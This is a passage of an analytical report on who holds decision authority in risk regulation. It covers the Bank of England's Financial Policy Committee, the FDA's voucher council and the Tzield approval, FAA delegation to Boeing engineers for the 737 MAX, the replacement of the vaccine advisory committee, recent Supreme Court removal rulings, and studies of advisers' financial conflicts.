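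Even for interest rate decisions, feedback is slower than it looks. A rate change takes about two years to have its full effect on prices, and new shocks arrive in the meantime. In July 2026 the dissenting members pointed out that inflation had exceeded 2% for more than five years. Much of the excess came from energy prices, which the committee cannot control, so the missed target is not clear evidence of bad votes. The inflation figure also does not determine how many jobs to risk in order to bring inflation down faster.

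Financial stability has none of these advantages. HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) describes the aim as avoiding serious interruptions to vital services such as payments and lending, but does not say how small the chance of a crisis should be. As with reactor accidents, experience is also a poor guide to whether the risk is low enough. A committee that let the chance of a banking crisis reach 4% a year would still have a 59% chance of seeing none in 13 years, compared with 88% for a committee that held it to 1%.

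Parliament nonetheless gave outsiders a vote on financial stability, so a clear target and quick feedback cannot fully explain why experts get votes. The interest-rate committee already existed as a model, and the crisis of 2007–09 had discredited the previous arrangements. Banks also bear the costs of a cautious decision first, and the public is less likely to notice those costs than a nearby reactor or a drug that a relative cannot get.

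The government has kept some influence through a letter of recommendations that the Chancellor sends to the Financial Policy Committee. The committee, which includes experts, replies in public and makes the decisions. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, asked it to deliver its planned changes to bank capital rules "as quickly as possible" and to consider how its mortgage limits could better support home ownership.

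The committee's habit of seeking consensus makes the slow feedback harder to deal with. In 2016, after the vote to leave the EU, it lowered the extra capital that banks had to hold. John Vickers, a former Bank official, had argued that banks already held too little, but the committee reported a consensus (*Bank of England records no dissent over lowering bank capital buffer*). In a later published record, it reported that "some members" saw reasons to doubt that the buffer was adequate, but did not name them (City A.M.'s *Bank of England bosses concerned banks’ financial stability buffers are not high*).

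Central Banking's *BoE's Kohn and Taylor foresee FPC divisions* covers a parliamentary hearing on the reappointment of Donald Kohn and Martin Taylor, two outside members of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Kohn wanted the committee always to seek consensus but did not rule out votes. One advantage of consensus is that banks may find it harder to resist a decision that nobody opposed. But because a crisis may not come for decades, the reasons members gave at the time are almost the only evidence of how well they judged the risk.

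Anonymity also makes capture harder to detect. When HM Treasury advertised a seat on the committee, it asked for a strong record in senior financial roles (*External Member*, 2026). The job pays £102,000 a year for about 92 days' work. In November the Chancellor gave a seat, starting in January 2027, to Daniel Pinto, a former vice chairman of the American bank JPMorgan Chase (Financial News' *Chancellor appoints former JPMorgan vice chairman Daniel Pinto* (2026)). Someone who has run a large bank knows things about risk that officials do not, but may sympathise with banks that find their capital rules too strict.

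The law requires members to disclose their interests, and the committee decides whether a member with a conflict may take part. The Bank can also remove an outsider whose financial interests would substantially interfere with the job, if the Chancellor agrees. These rules deal with money a member could still make, but not with opinions formed over a career in banking. Researchers could test for such opinions by comparing former bankers with the other members, as they have compared outsiders with officials on interest rates. The Bank would first have to publish each member's view on bank capital under the member's name.

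## Who signs the finding: staff, senior officials or company engineers

The Bank of England's committees vote on a few large questions a year. Drug and aircraft regulators settle thousands of smaller ones, and one person signs for most of them. That person is normally a civil servant who supervises the scientists or engineers on the review. The authority to sign can also pass to senior officials appointed by politicians, or to engineers employed by the company seeking approval. Either change affects whose expertise counts, even if the evidence stays the same.

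In 2025, the FDA shifted some authority over findings from its reviewers to senior officials by adding a council of them that considers selected drugs after the reviewers do and before the decision. The FAA has delegated authority to company engineers for decades, and Boeing's engineers approved much of the 737 MAX on the agency's behalf.

### A council above the reviewers

An office director in the FDA's drug centre normally signs the approval of a drug with a new active ingredient, and a division director signs for new uses of an existing drug. In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced national priority vouchers, which promised selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. Most of the details come from the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), a chapter of the agency's staff manual that took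 effect on 15 January.

The commissioner chaired the council. Its members were the principal deputy commissioner, the chief medical officer and deputy, the heads of the drug and biologics centres, two of the commissioner's advisers, and one or more subject experts, such as the director of the division that had reviewed the drug. The centre heads could bring their deputies or send them instead.

The review team supplied background papers three to five days before the meeting, which took place a week or two before the target date. At the meeting, the team presented its analysis and a preliminary recommendation. The council members present then voted on a recommendation by simple majority, and the centre director settled any tie. After the vote, the centre director weighed the council's view against the team's and made the final recommendation, giving written reasons whether or not the council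 agreed. The commissioner led the discussion but had no vote on approvals. The minutes recorded attendance and the result of the vote.

On paper, this combined an advisory vote with a duty to respond, both inside the agency, but in practice the council was a weaker check. The manual set no quorum, so if five members came, three could carry a vote. The centre director voted as a member, broke ties and then ruled on the council's advice. In comments opposing the programme, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group (CSPI, 2026), pointed out that many members reported to the commissioner and were likely to feel the chair's influence.

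Several insiders told Perrone (2026) that staff reviewers had no vote on the council (*FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, Associated Press). The manual allowed a seat for their division director, who could have represented their views. But most of the voters would have known the application only from a few days' reading and a presentation.

Perrone also reported that George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug centre, and Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, had declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted its legality. Responsibility passed to the deputy chief medical officer. The manual gives that officer the final say over which drugs receive vouchers but leaves approval to the drug's centre, so officials may have been unsure which decision they were signing. Whoever signs an approval certifies that the drug meets the legal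 standard, and may have to defend that finding in an investigation or a lawsuit.

### The case for speed and joint discussion

The FDA modelled the council on a hospital's tumour board, where surgeons, radiologists and cancer doctors discuss a patient together. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA to Launch National Priority Voucher Program to Speed Drug Reviews* (2025) described the idea as replacing a fragmented process with a single day of joint review. Usually each discipline writes its own review, and disagreements may surface late. A joint meeting can reveal them sooner, and the experiments on interest-rate committees suggest that groups decide better when they discuss a problem than when they only vote.

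Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) quoted Makary's defence that "we've got to try new things". FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that reviewers still wrote independent recommendations and that the standard for approval did not change. Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Perrone that the law gives the commissioner broad discretion over how the agency organises its reviews. There is also a democratic argument for letting appointees decide how much risk is acceptable, since they answer to an elected president in a way that career reviewers do not.

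The programme saved time, but less than promised. CSPI found that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the voucher. One of those drugs received its voucher only three days before approval, and the other six averaged 119 days. By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them eight months or more ahead of the normal schedule, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). But the FDA made the two most recent approvals without the council, so it could evidently move quickly without a vote by senior officials. One of these drugs, daraxonrasib for pancreatic cancer, took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs usually take under older fast-track schemes.

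Some reviewers thought the speed made reviews less careful. Perrone reported that Eli Lilly wanted the FDA to take one week, instead of the usual 60 days, to check whether the application for an obesity pill was complete, and that they settled on two weeks. According to one person involved, some data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and a senior official told reviewers that they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. But the FDA delayed several voucher reviews, and two regulatory experts told Reuters that this was reassuring.

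The choice of drugs is a better reason to worry about capture. Makary valued a voucher at more than $100 million, as the former FDA official Grail Sipes notes in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process*. The White House announced some vouchers alongside companies' promises to cut prices, and CSPI counted ten of the 22 drugs as coming from companies with such deals. CSPI found no stated reason for 13 of the awards. This doesn't show that the council approved a bad drug, but officials who award something so valuable for political reasons have a stake in the drug's success when they later vote on it.

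### Tzield and the missing reasons

Tzield is Sanofi's brand of teplizumab, an antibody that slows the immune attack behind type 1 diabetes. The FDA approved it in 2022 to delay the stage at which patients need insulin. Sanofi then sought approval for people who had just reached that stage. In its main trial, treated children kept more of their C-peptide, a substance that shows how much insulin the body still makes. The reviewers considered this enough for accelerated approval.

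The council discussed and voted on Tzield three times, once in October 2025 and twice in April 2026. Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting head of the drug centre, objected at every meeting. She thought the drug's benefits did not outweigh its risks, including cancer, reactivation of the Epstein-Barr virus and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. On 9 April she told the reviewers that she could not approve it. McKenzie, in *Sanofi requests removal of Tzield from CNPV program after Høeg gets involved*, relays a report that Høeg called for an outside panel once it became clear that she would otherwise have to override the staff. On 21 April, the day the decision was due, the FDA told the company that it would miss the deadline in order to hold the panel.

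Makary resigned on 12 May, and Høeg left within days. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Revamp Begins With the Departure of a Marty Makary Ally* (2026) reported that her deputy, Michael Davis, would take over. Davis reread the reviews and on 12 June signed a memo that is the main source for what happened inside the agency. The memo gives no vote tallies. It records that Høeg left no written review of the safety data or of the staff's case, so Davis had no opposing argument to set out. The specialist reviews, including one that Høeg had requested, all supported approval with stronger warnings. The division approved the drug that afternoon for patients aged 8 to 17. Davis noted that the division had held the authority to sign.

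BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) concluded that the voucher process had let political appointees overrule career staff without documenting their evidence. That is a fair reading, although a successor who disagreed with Høeg wrote the memo, and Høeg's concerns had some basis. The FDA's virus specialists recommended a boxed warning about Epstein-Barr, and the final label has one. FDA's *Approval Package* (2026) includes 2018 minutes in which staff told the developer that C-peptide was not a well-validated predictor of benefit. In 2023 staff still thought it unclear whether the treatment would change an outcome that matters to patients. A trial to settle this should finish in June 2029.

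An outside panel would therefore have had a real question to discuss. Davis decided against one because panels take time and none of the reviews had asked for it. Høeg may have been entitled to be more cautious than the reviewers about giving children a drug with uncertain benefits. But she did not write down her reasons, so nobody can tell whether she read the data differently or accepted the staff's estimates but wanted a wider margin of safety.

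The manual required the centre director to explain a recommendation in writing, but postponing a decision may not count as a recommendation. The manual also committed the FDA to publishing the council's materials only if it approved the drug. If Høeg's view had prevailed, the public might never have seen the staff's case. A published rejection letter would have given only the agency's reasons.

By June nearly every seat on the council was vacant or held by an acting official, according to *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (Turow, 2026). On 12 November McGovern relayed a Reuters report that the FDA had shelved the voucher programme and that career scientists again controlled review timelines. The health department said the pilot was continuing, but the FDA had awarded no vouchers since Makary left. Troy had warned that a programme based on press releases could disappear as easily as it had been set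 up.

### Company engineers who act for the FAA

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate tests, inspections and findings to qualified private people. Defenders of delegation argue that the agency could not work without it. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the acting head of the FAA, told senators that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A manufacturer's engineers also know a new system better than any outsider. In the economic models, delegation is the better choice when experts have this advantage and their bias is small.

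To get a new design approved, a manufacturer lists the safety rules that apply and explains how it will show that the aircraft meets each one. The FAA decides which of these plans to check itself and delegates the rest. The company's engineers run the tests and calculations. For the delegated plans, colleagues whom the FAA has authorised to act for it check the work and sign that the design complies. The FAA then issues the certificate, relying on its own findings and theirs.

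The FAA used to appoint these engineers one by one, and they dealt directly with its specialists. A 2005 rule let the agency authorise a whole company instead, and Boeing received that status in 2009. Boeing then chose the engineers, who reported to Boeing managers. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 engineers in this role. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016.

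### How the MAX's software passed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At steep nose-up angles the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the control column easier to pull when FAA rules required it to get harder. To fix this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

In the original design, MCAS worked only in tight, high-speed turns. It needed two signals, a steep angle and a high g-force, and could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. Flight tests in early 2016 revealed a similar problem at low speed, so Boeing extended the software. It could now move the tail by 2.5 degrees and no longer needed the g-force signal, so a single faulty angle sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

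The amount of proof the FAA's rules require depends on how bad a failure would be. Suppose each aircraft in a fleet of 400 flies 3,000 hours a year.

| Rating of the failure | Highest acceptable rate | What that allows across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 12 a year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours | One every 8 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours, and never from a single fault | One every 830 years |

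Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. In doing so, it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Much of the safety case thus depended on this assumption about pilots, and Boeing also approved most of the work itself.

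Some FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. The training officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

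On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed and killed all 189 people on board. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabilizer and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. The FAA had estimated the risk in writing but did not act on it strongly enough, and that failure had little to do with delegation.

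### What the investigators found

The FAA asked safety experts from NASA, its own staff and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. The group, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's documents described MCAS in fragments, so nobody at the FAA could assess it as a whole. If the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have opened an issue paper, a formal record of a technical question, the applicant's answer and the agency's position. The reviewers also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, and wanted those engineers to be able to talk to the agency without fear of punishment.

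In September 2020 the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee published a longer report based on internal Boeing documents. It found that several engineers acting for the FAA had known of the ten-second simulator result and none had told the agency. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it new might bring more scrutiny and pilot training. Another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data but did not take them to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised engineers who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

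The House report also criticised FAA managers. Several FAA specialists had objected that the MAX's rudder cables lacked enough protection from fragments of a broken engine, but managers accepted Boeing's design. When a senior official sides with the company against the agency's staff, the decision can shift authority to both the official and the company.

An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and worth keeping, with improvements. American airlines had gone almost eleven years without a major fatal crash while relying on it, although a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Having FAA staff sign the findings would not have been enough, because the agency's engineers would still have worked from Boeing's description of the software. Japan's nuclear regulator made every decision itself and still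 accepted earthquake data that Chubu had selected.

### What changed after 2020

Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, the FAA must approve each engineer whom a company picks to act on the FAA's behalf. The company must let those engineers contact the agency directly, and a supervisor who interferes with their work faces civil penalties. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Those assumptions were the weak point in the MCAS assessment. Manufacturers must also disclose systems that can act on critical controls without a pilot's command.

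These are improvements, but the engineers still work for Boeing. A panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that the company had reorganised its certification staff to make retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first.

Boeing has kept most of its authority over designs, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed the company's authorisation for three years. But the agency was stricter about airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began issuing them in alternate weeks.

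### Could a specialist force an answer?

A good test of either arrangement is whether specialists who disagree can put their objection on the record and whether the decision-maker has to answer it. FDA reviewers could put theirs on the record. Their reviews of Tzield were final and nobody could alter them, so the case for approval remained on file after Høeg, the official who opposed it, had left, and her successor acted on it within a month. But the rules did not secure a timely answer from Høeg. The objection to eteplirsen did receive a timely answer in 2016, through a formal appeal.

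Boeing engineers' doubts about MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, stayed in company files and emails, so the FAA had no objection to answer. Most of the record became public only after two crashes had killed 346 people. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 lets company engineers take concerns directly to the FAA, but nothing in it seems to require the agency to reply in writing before it certifies the aircraft.

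At Boeing the specialists had reason to be more cautious than the company, while at the FDA the staff wanted to approve a drug and the appointee wanted to wait. A duty to answer objections should therefore protect anyone who objects, whether or not they want more caution. It would have helped Høeg too, since Davis would have had to respond to her argument if she had written one.

Both agencies could close the gap with small changes. The FDA could require written reasons when an official postpones a decision against the staff's advice, and publish them whatever the outcome. The FAA already has the issue paper, but only its own staff can open one, and only if they know of a problem. Letting a company's authorised engineers open one, and requiring the FAA to settle it before issuing a certificate, would give the people who know the design best a way to raise problems.

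## Appointment, removal and conflicts of interest

Requiring officials to respond to specialists helps only the specialists who still hold their posts. An official who chooses a panel's members can largely determine how it votes, whether the vote is advisory or binding. Suppose each of nine members independently has a 40% chance of favouring a product. A majority then favours it about 27% of the time. If the official replaces three members with people certain to vote yes, only two of the other six need to vote yes, and the chance of a majority rises to about 77%.

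The public record of such a panel looks normal. Its members meet in the open and vote, and the official follows their advice.

### Replacing a vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised on vaccines since 1964. Its working groups review the evidence, the full committee votes in public, and the director of the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adopts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The vote is advisory, but the Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) lists laws that tie insurance coverage and public funding to the committee's work. Private insurers and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, must cover the vaccines that the committee recommends once the director has adopted its advice. Veterans' benefits follow the same schedule, and a federal programme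 that buys vaccines for children uses a list that the committee draws up.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026) gives the sequence of events.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Kennedy orders the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children |
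| 9 June 2025 | Kennedy dismisses all 17 committee members |
| June 2025 | The new committee votes against flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, a preservative |
| September 2025 | It votes to replace the routine COVID-19 recommendation with a decision between patient and doctor |
| December 2025 | It votes for the same change to hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, for babies whose mothers test negative |
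| 5 January 2026 | The CDC's acting director cuts the childhood vaccine schedule without a committee vote |
| 16 March 2026 | A federal judge suspends the January schedule, the three votes and 13 of the 15 appointments |

Kennedy said that conflicts of interest plagued the old committee. He named the first replacements two days after the dismissals. Appointments had historically taken about two years and included outreach to professional bodies, letters of recommendation and a review by the committee's steering group.

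The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued over Kennedy's changes to ACIP, claiming that he had picked members whose views on vaccines matched his own (Fierce Healthcare, *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP changes to move forward*). Judge Brian Murphy in Boston relied mainly on the members' credentials and on missed procedural steps, which a court can check more easily than a secretary's motives. He found that six of the 15 new members seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines, three had only a loose connection and at least six had none. The committee therefore probably did not meet the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement that it be "fairly balanced".

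Murphy also held that the CDC could not change the schedule without the committee, because Congress had named the committee in the laws on coverage. The ruling in effect made referral to the committee mandatory, and a secretary who must consult a committee has more reason to replace its members than one who can bypass it.

### The appeal

The government appealed only against the suspension of the appointments, so the three votes and the January schedule stay suspended whatever the appeal court decides. It mainly argues that an appointment to an advisory committee has no legal effect, because a recommendation binds nobody until the director adopts it. On this view, the medical groups should challenge the adoption rather than the membership. The Department of Justice also objects that Murphy assessed the new members one by one without naming a legal standard, which could lead judges to vet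 advisers across the government. It also argues that he suspended members he had not found unqualified, leaving the committee with too few people to act.

The government's first argument relies on the plaintiffs' own position. Murphy had asked whether a 2025 Supreme Court ruling on another health panel took the vaccine committee outside the Advisory Committee Act. The medical groups replied that the committee was still mainly advisory, because its recommendations take effect only if the director adopts them. If that is so, the government says, the committee's membership cannot have injured them. The plaintiffs therefore need the committee to be both advisory and able to harm them. It can be both, since the director may reject its advice but insurers must act on whatever the director accepts.

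The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2026) points out that the government never argues that the new committee was balanced. It adds that Murphy expressly declined to stop the committee from meeting or to choose its members, so Kennedy could appoint a balanced committee at any time. To illustrate the stakes, it cites the 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all newborns against hepatitis B, after which annual cases in children fell from 16,000 to fewer than 20.

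In practice the order stopped the meetings, and one of the plaintiffs, the Massachusetts Public Health Alliance, welcomed it for that reason (American College of Physicians, *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments*, 2026). The committee normally meets three times a year, and by late June it had cancelled its second meeting of 2026 (Serebrov, *Uncertainty reigns as ACIP remains on court hold*, 2026).

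The appeal court in Boston heard the case on 6 October 2026 but did not rule that day. The government's lawyer said that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee while a judge might block any new appointment. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees, and found it hard to tell what harm the block was meant to prevent. The committee had not met since March, and its October meeting was also unlikely to go ahead.

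The government's strongest argument is against the remedy. Murphy had already suspended the three votes, so also suspending the members mainly prevented new recommendations, including useful ones. In June the Department of Justice warned that Moderna's new mRNA flu vaccine, if the FDA licensed it, would need a committee recommendation before insurers had to cover it. The FDA licensed it in August, when there was still no working committee to consider it. But lifting the suspension would let the same unbalanced group vote again, and in nearly seven months Kennedy had not tested whether Murphy would accept a better qualified group.

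Kennedy dismissed the old committee in a day, but choosing a new one by the traditional method would take about two years. Murphy did not reinstate the 17 former members, so even if the plaintiffs win, the committee will be empty and they will have only a promise of fairer appointments.

### A narrow vote on peptides

In July 2026 another federal panel gave the answer Kennedy favoured, this time by a small margin. The FDA had asked its advisers about four peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness influencers promote for healing wounds, treating bowel disease and losing weight. In 2023, because of safety concerns, the agency had stopped compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines for individual patients, from making them. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reported that the panel recommended lifting the restriction on all four, although nobody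 had rigorously tested them for these uses.

With votes this close, one or two seats could have decided the outcome. The FDA normally publishes a call for nominations when it needs committee members. But GAO explains that regulations also let the health secretary, the assistant secretary for health and the FDA commissioner appoint members themselves, and that the FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting.

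The narrow margin is not evidence that anyone used those powers to shape the result. A fully hand-picked panel would probably have produced a wider margin, and some experts may have preferred pharmacies to an unregulated market. To judge whether the selection was fair, an outsider would need to know who nominated each member, by which route and how long before the meeting. The FDA could easily publish those details with the list of members.

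### Why a binding vote needs a supervisor

American law makes it hard to solve these problems by giving experts both a binding vote and a protected seat. Anyone who exercises significant federal authority is an "officer" under the Constitution. The President must appoint senior officers with the Senate's consent. A department head may appoint "inferior" officers if Congress allows it, but they must answer to a superior. An adviser whose votes have no legal effect is normally not an officer. When Congress gives a panel's votes legal force, it must therefore either give the panel a supervisor or require Senate confirmation for each member.

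The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). The case concerned the US Preventive Services Task Force, 16 volunteer experts who grade screening tests and other preventive care. Insurers must cover, at no cost to the patient, any service the task force gives one of its top two grades. Braidwood, a Christian-owned business in Texas, objected to covering drugs that prevent HIV, and argued that the task force's members had so much power that they needed Senate confirmation.

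The Court held, by six votes to three, that the members were inferior officers and that the health secretary had lawfully appointed them. It reasoned that the secretary could dismiss them at will and could review and block their recommendations before they took effect. Congress had said that the task force should be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure, but the majority did not read this as a limit on the secretary's power to dismiss members.

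The *Braidwood* ruling preserved free preventive care for millions of people by confirming that a political appointee controls the experts who decide which services it covers. Within two weeks, Kennedy postponed the task force's next meeting. Under the ruling, an expert panel may make decisions that bind insurers only if an official can overrule the panel or replace its members.

The Court had applied similar reasoning in 2021 to the technically trained judges who hear patent disputes. It held that their rulings could not be exempt from review, and gave the head of the patent office the power to review them. The NRC's licensing boards already meet this condition, because the commissioners can reverse their rulings.

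### Commissioners after *Slaughter* and *Cook*

The Senate confirms members of a regulatory commission, so their appointments are less of a problem. Their independence used to depend on removal protection, a legal rule that an official can be dismissed only for stated causes such as misconduct. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

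In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, saying only that keeping her was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners from removal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates companies and imposes penalties, and that the Constitution gives this power to the President. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent accused the majority of granting the President "unbridled authority" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

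The same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. In *Trump v. Cook* the Court voted five to four to leave a lower court's order in place, so Cook kept her seat while the case continued. The majority thought the Federal Reserve probably belonged to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power, and relied heavily on the country's tradition of shielding central banks from politics. It held that the President had to give a governor notice and a chance to reply. The ruling is interim, and the President may try again with the proper procedure.

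The NRC looks much more like the Federal Trade Commission than the Federal Reserve, because it writes binding rules, grants licences and fines companies that break its rules. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that the dissenting justices named the NRC among the agencies whose leaders the President could now dismiss, and that lower courts will decide agency by agency whether he can.

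The power to dismiss commissioners can change a decision even without new appointments. Suppose three of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oppose the President's plan to relax a safety rule. If the President dismisses two of them, the remaining three members are still enough for the Commission to act, and they approve the plan by 2–1 without the Senate having to confirm anyone. If commissioners were protected from removal, the President would have to wait for a term to expire, which normally happens once a year, and then persuade the Senate to confirm a successor. Commissioners may also change their votes because they know they could be dismissed.

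The democratic argument for letting elected politicians decide how much risk is acceptable applies here too, since voters can punish the President's party but not a commissioner. It is weaker for technical findings, such as whether a cooling system will work, because election results are not evidence about such questions. A commission decides both acceptable risk and technical findings in a single vote, and the Court's rule does not distinguish between them.

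*Slaughter* may still let Congress protect the members of a purely advisory panel, such as the NRC's reactor safeguards committee, from presidential removal. Roberts wrote that a body that exercises no executive power need not be subject to such removal, but nobody has tested in court whether this covers advisory panels. If it does, Congress could give experts either protection from removal or a binding vote, but seldom both. Britain and Japan can give experts both, as they do for the outside experts on the Bank of England's committees and for Japan's nuclear commissioners.

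### What financial ties do to votes

Conflict-of-interest rules are another way to control appointments, since they determine who may not serve. They are based on the assumption that money affects votes. Two studies of FDA drug panels tested this assumption.

A 2006 study in *JAMA*, led by Peter Lurie, covered 221 meetings of FDA advisory panels between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. Of all participants, 28% disclosed a conflict, but the FDA recused only about 1%. Lurie's team found a weak relationship between conflicts and votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict would often have made the tally less favourable to the drug, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting.

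The health economist Genevieve Kanter (then Pham-Kanter) published a larger study in 2014. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and grouped members by the kind of tie they had.

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members who had no ties | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 times | Yes |
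| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times | No |
| Served on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | Yes |

A member who would otherwise have a 50% chance of voting for the sponsor would do so about 60% of the time with an exclusive tie to it, and about 83% of the time after serving only on its advisory board. The size of the advisory board effect is uncertain because probably few members were in that group. Members with ties to several companies voted much like members with none, perhaps because their interests partly cancelled out.

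Neither study proves that money changed anyone's mind. Companies tend to hire specialists who already believe in their approach, and those specialists might have voted the same way unpaid. Either way, the panel gets a member who leans towards the sponsor. But if the cause is that companies hire people who already agree with them, making members sell their shares or give up consulting fees will not remove that bias.

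The two studies are also consistent, because an exclusive tie to one company shifts a member's vote appreciably, but one or two such members on a panel of 15 rarely change the majority. Conflicts matter most in close votes, such as the 7–6 vote on eteplirsen, or when many experts in a small specialty have advisory ties to one company.

### How the FDA screens its advisers

A federal adviser generally may not take part in a matter that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. Before each meeting, FDA committee members list their investments, grants, contracts and other relationships that bear on the topic. Staff then decide whether to recuse anyone with a conflict. They can grant a waiver if the interest is too small to matter much, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict. A separate authorisation covers members with no financial conflict whose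 impartiality people might still question.

At FDA meetings on opioids, GAO found that just under 5% of invitations involved a recusal, waiver or authorisation, and the FDA let the member take part in about a third of those cases. GAO found similar results at other FDA committees. The 28% in Lurie's study is not directly comparable, because it includes every conflict that members disclosed, while GAO counted only those that led the FDA to act. Screening also became stricter between the two studies. Congress limited waivers in 2007, then dropped the limit in 2012, when it also told the FDA to publish guidance on how it judges financial conflicts.

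In March 2026 GAO reported that the FDA still had not finished that guidance, more than 13 years later. The FDA also had not posted its interim methods on its website or explained how it screens guest speakers. The health department agreed to fix all three. The FDA must publish the type and size of any financial interest it waives, with its reasons, at least 15 days before the meeting. It does not disclose the other authorisations, and FDA officials say this is because ethics regulations generally forbid it. Researchers therefore cannot test whether members who receive those authorisations vote differently.

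GAO did not review the FDA's newer expert panels, such as those on antidepressants and hormone therapy. FDA officials told GAO that the Advisory Committee Act does not cover these panels. An agency can therefore avoid the Act's balance requirement by putting its question to such a panel.

### The 2025 limits on industry members

In April 2025 Commissioner Makary announced that the FDA would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving on its committees, except where a statute requires them. He called their membership "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". The FDA allowed rare exceptions, for instance when only a company employee has the necessary scientific expertise. Company staff could still attend meetings and present their views, and the agency promised a larger role for patients and their carers.

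The policy probably changed few results. On the two committees that review opioids, for example, the industry representative has no vote, so removing the seat cannot directly change a vote count. The representative is also exempt from the conflict rules because that person openly represents industry. In Kanter's study, the members whose votes leaned towards a sponsor were outside experts with ties to it, and the policy did not affect most of them.

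Removing the industry representative from the committee probably did little harm, since the sponsor still presents its case and answers questions. The committee does lose someone who knows how companies make and test drugs but has no stake in the particular product. A rule that removes a declared interest but leaves less visible ones in place improves appearances more than it improves the vote. Appearances still matter if low trust leads patients to ignore a sound decision.

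### Do strict rules exclude the best-informed people?

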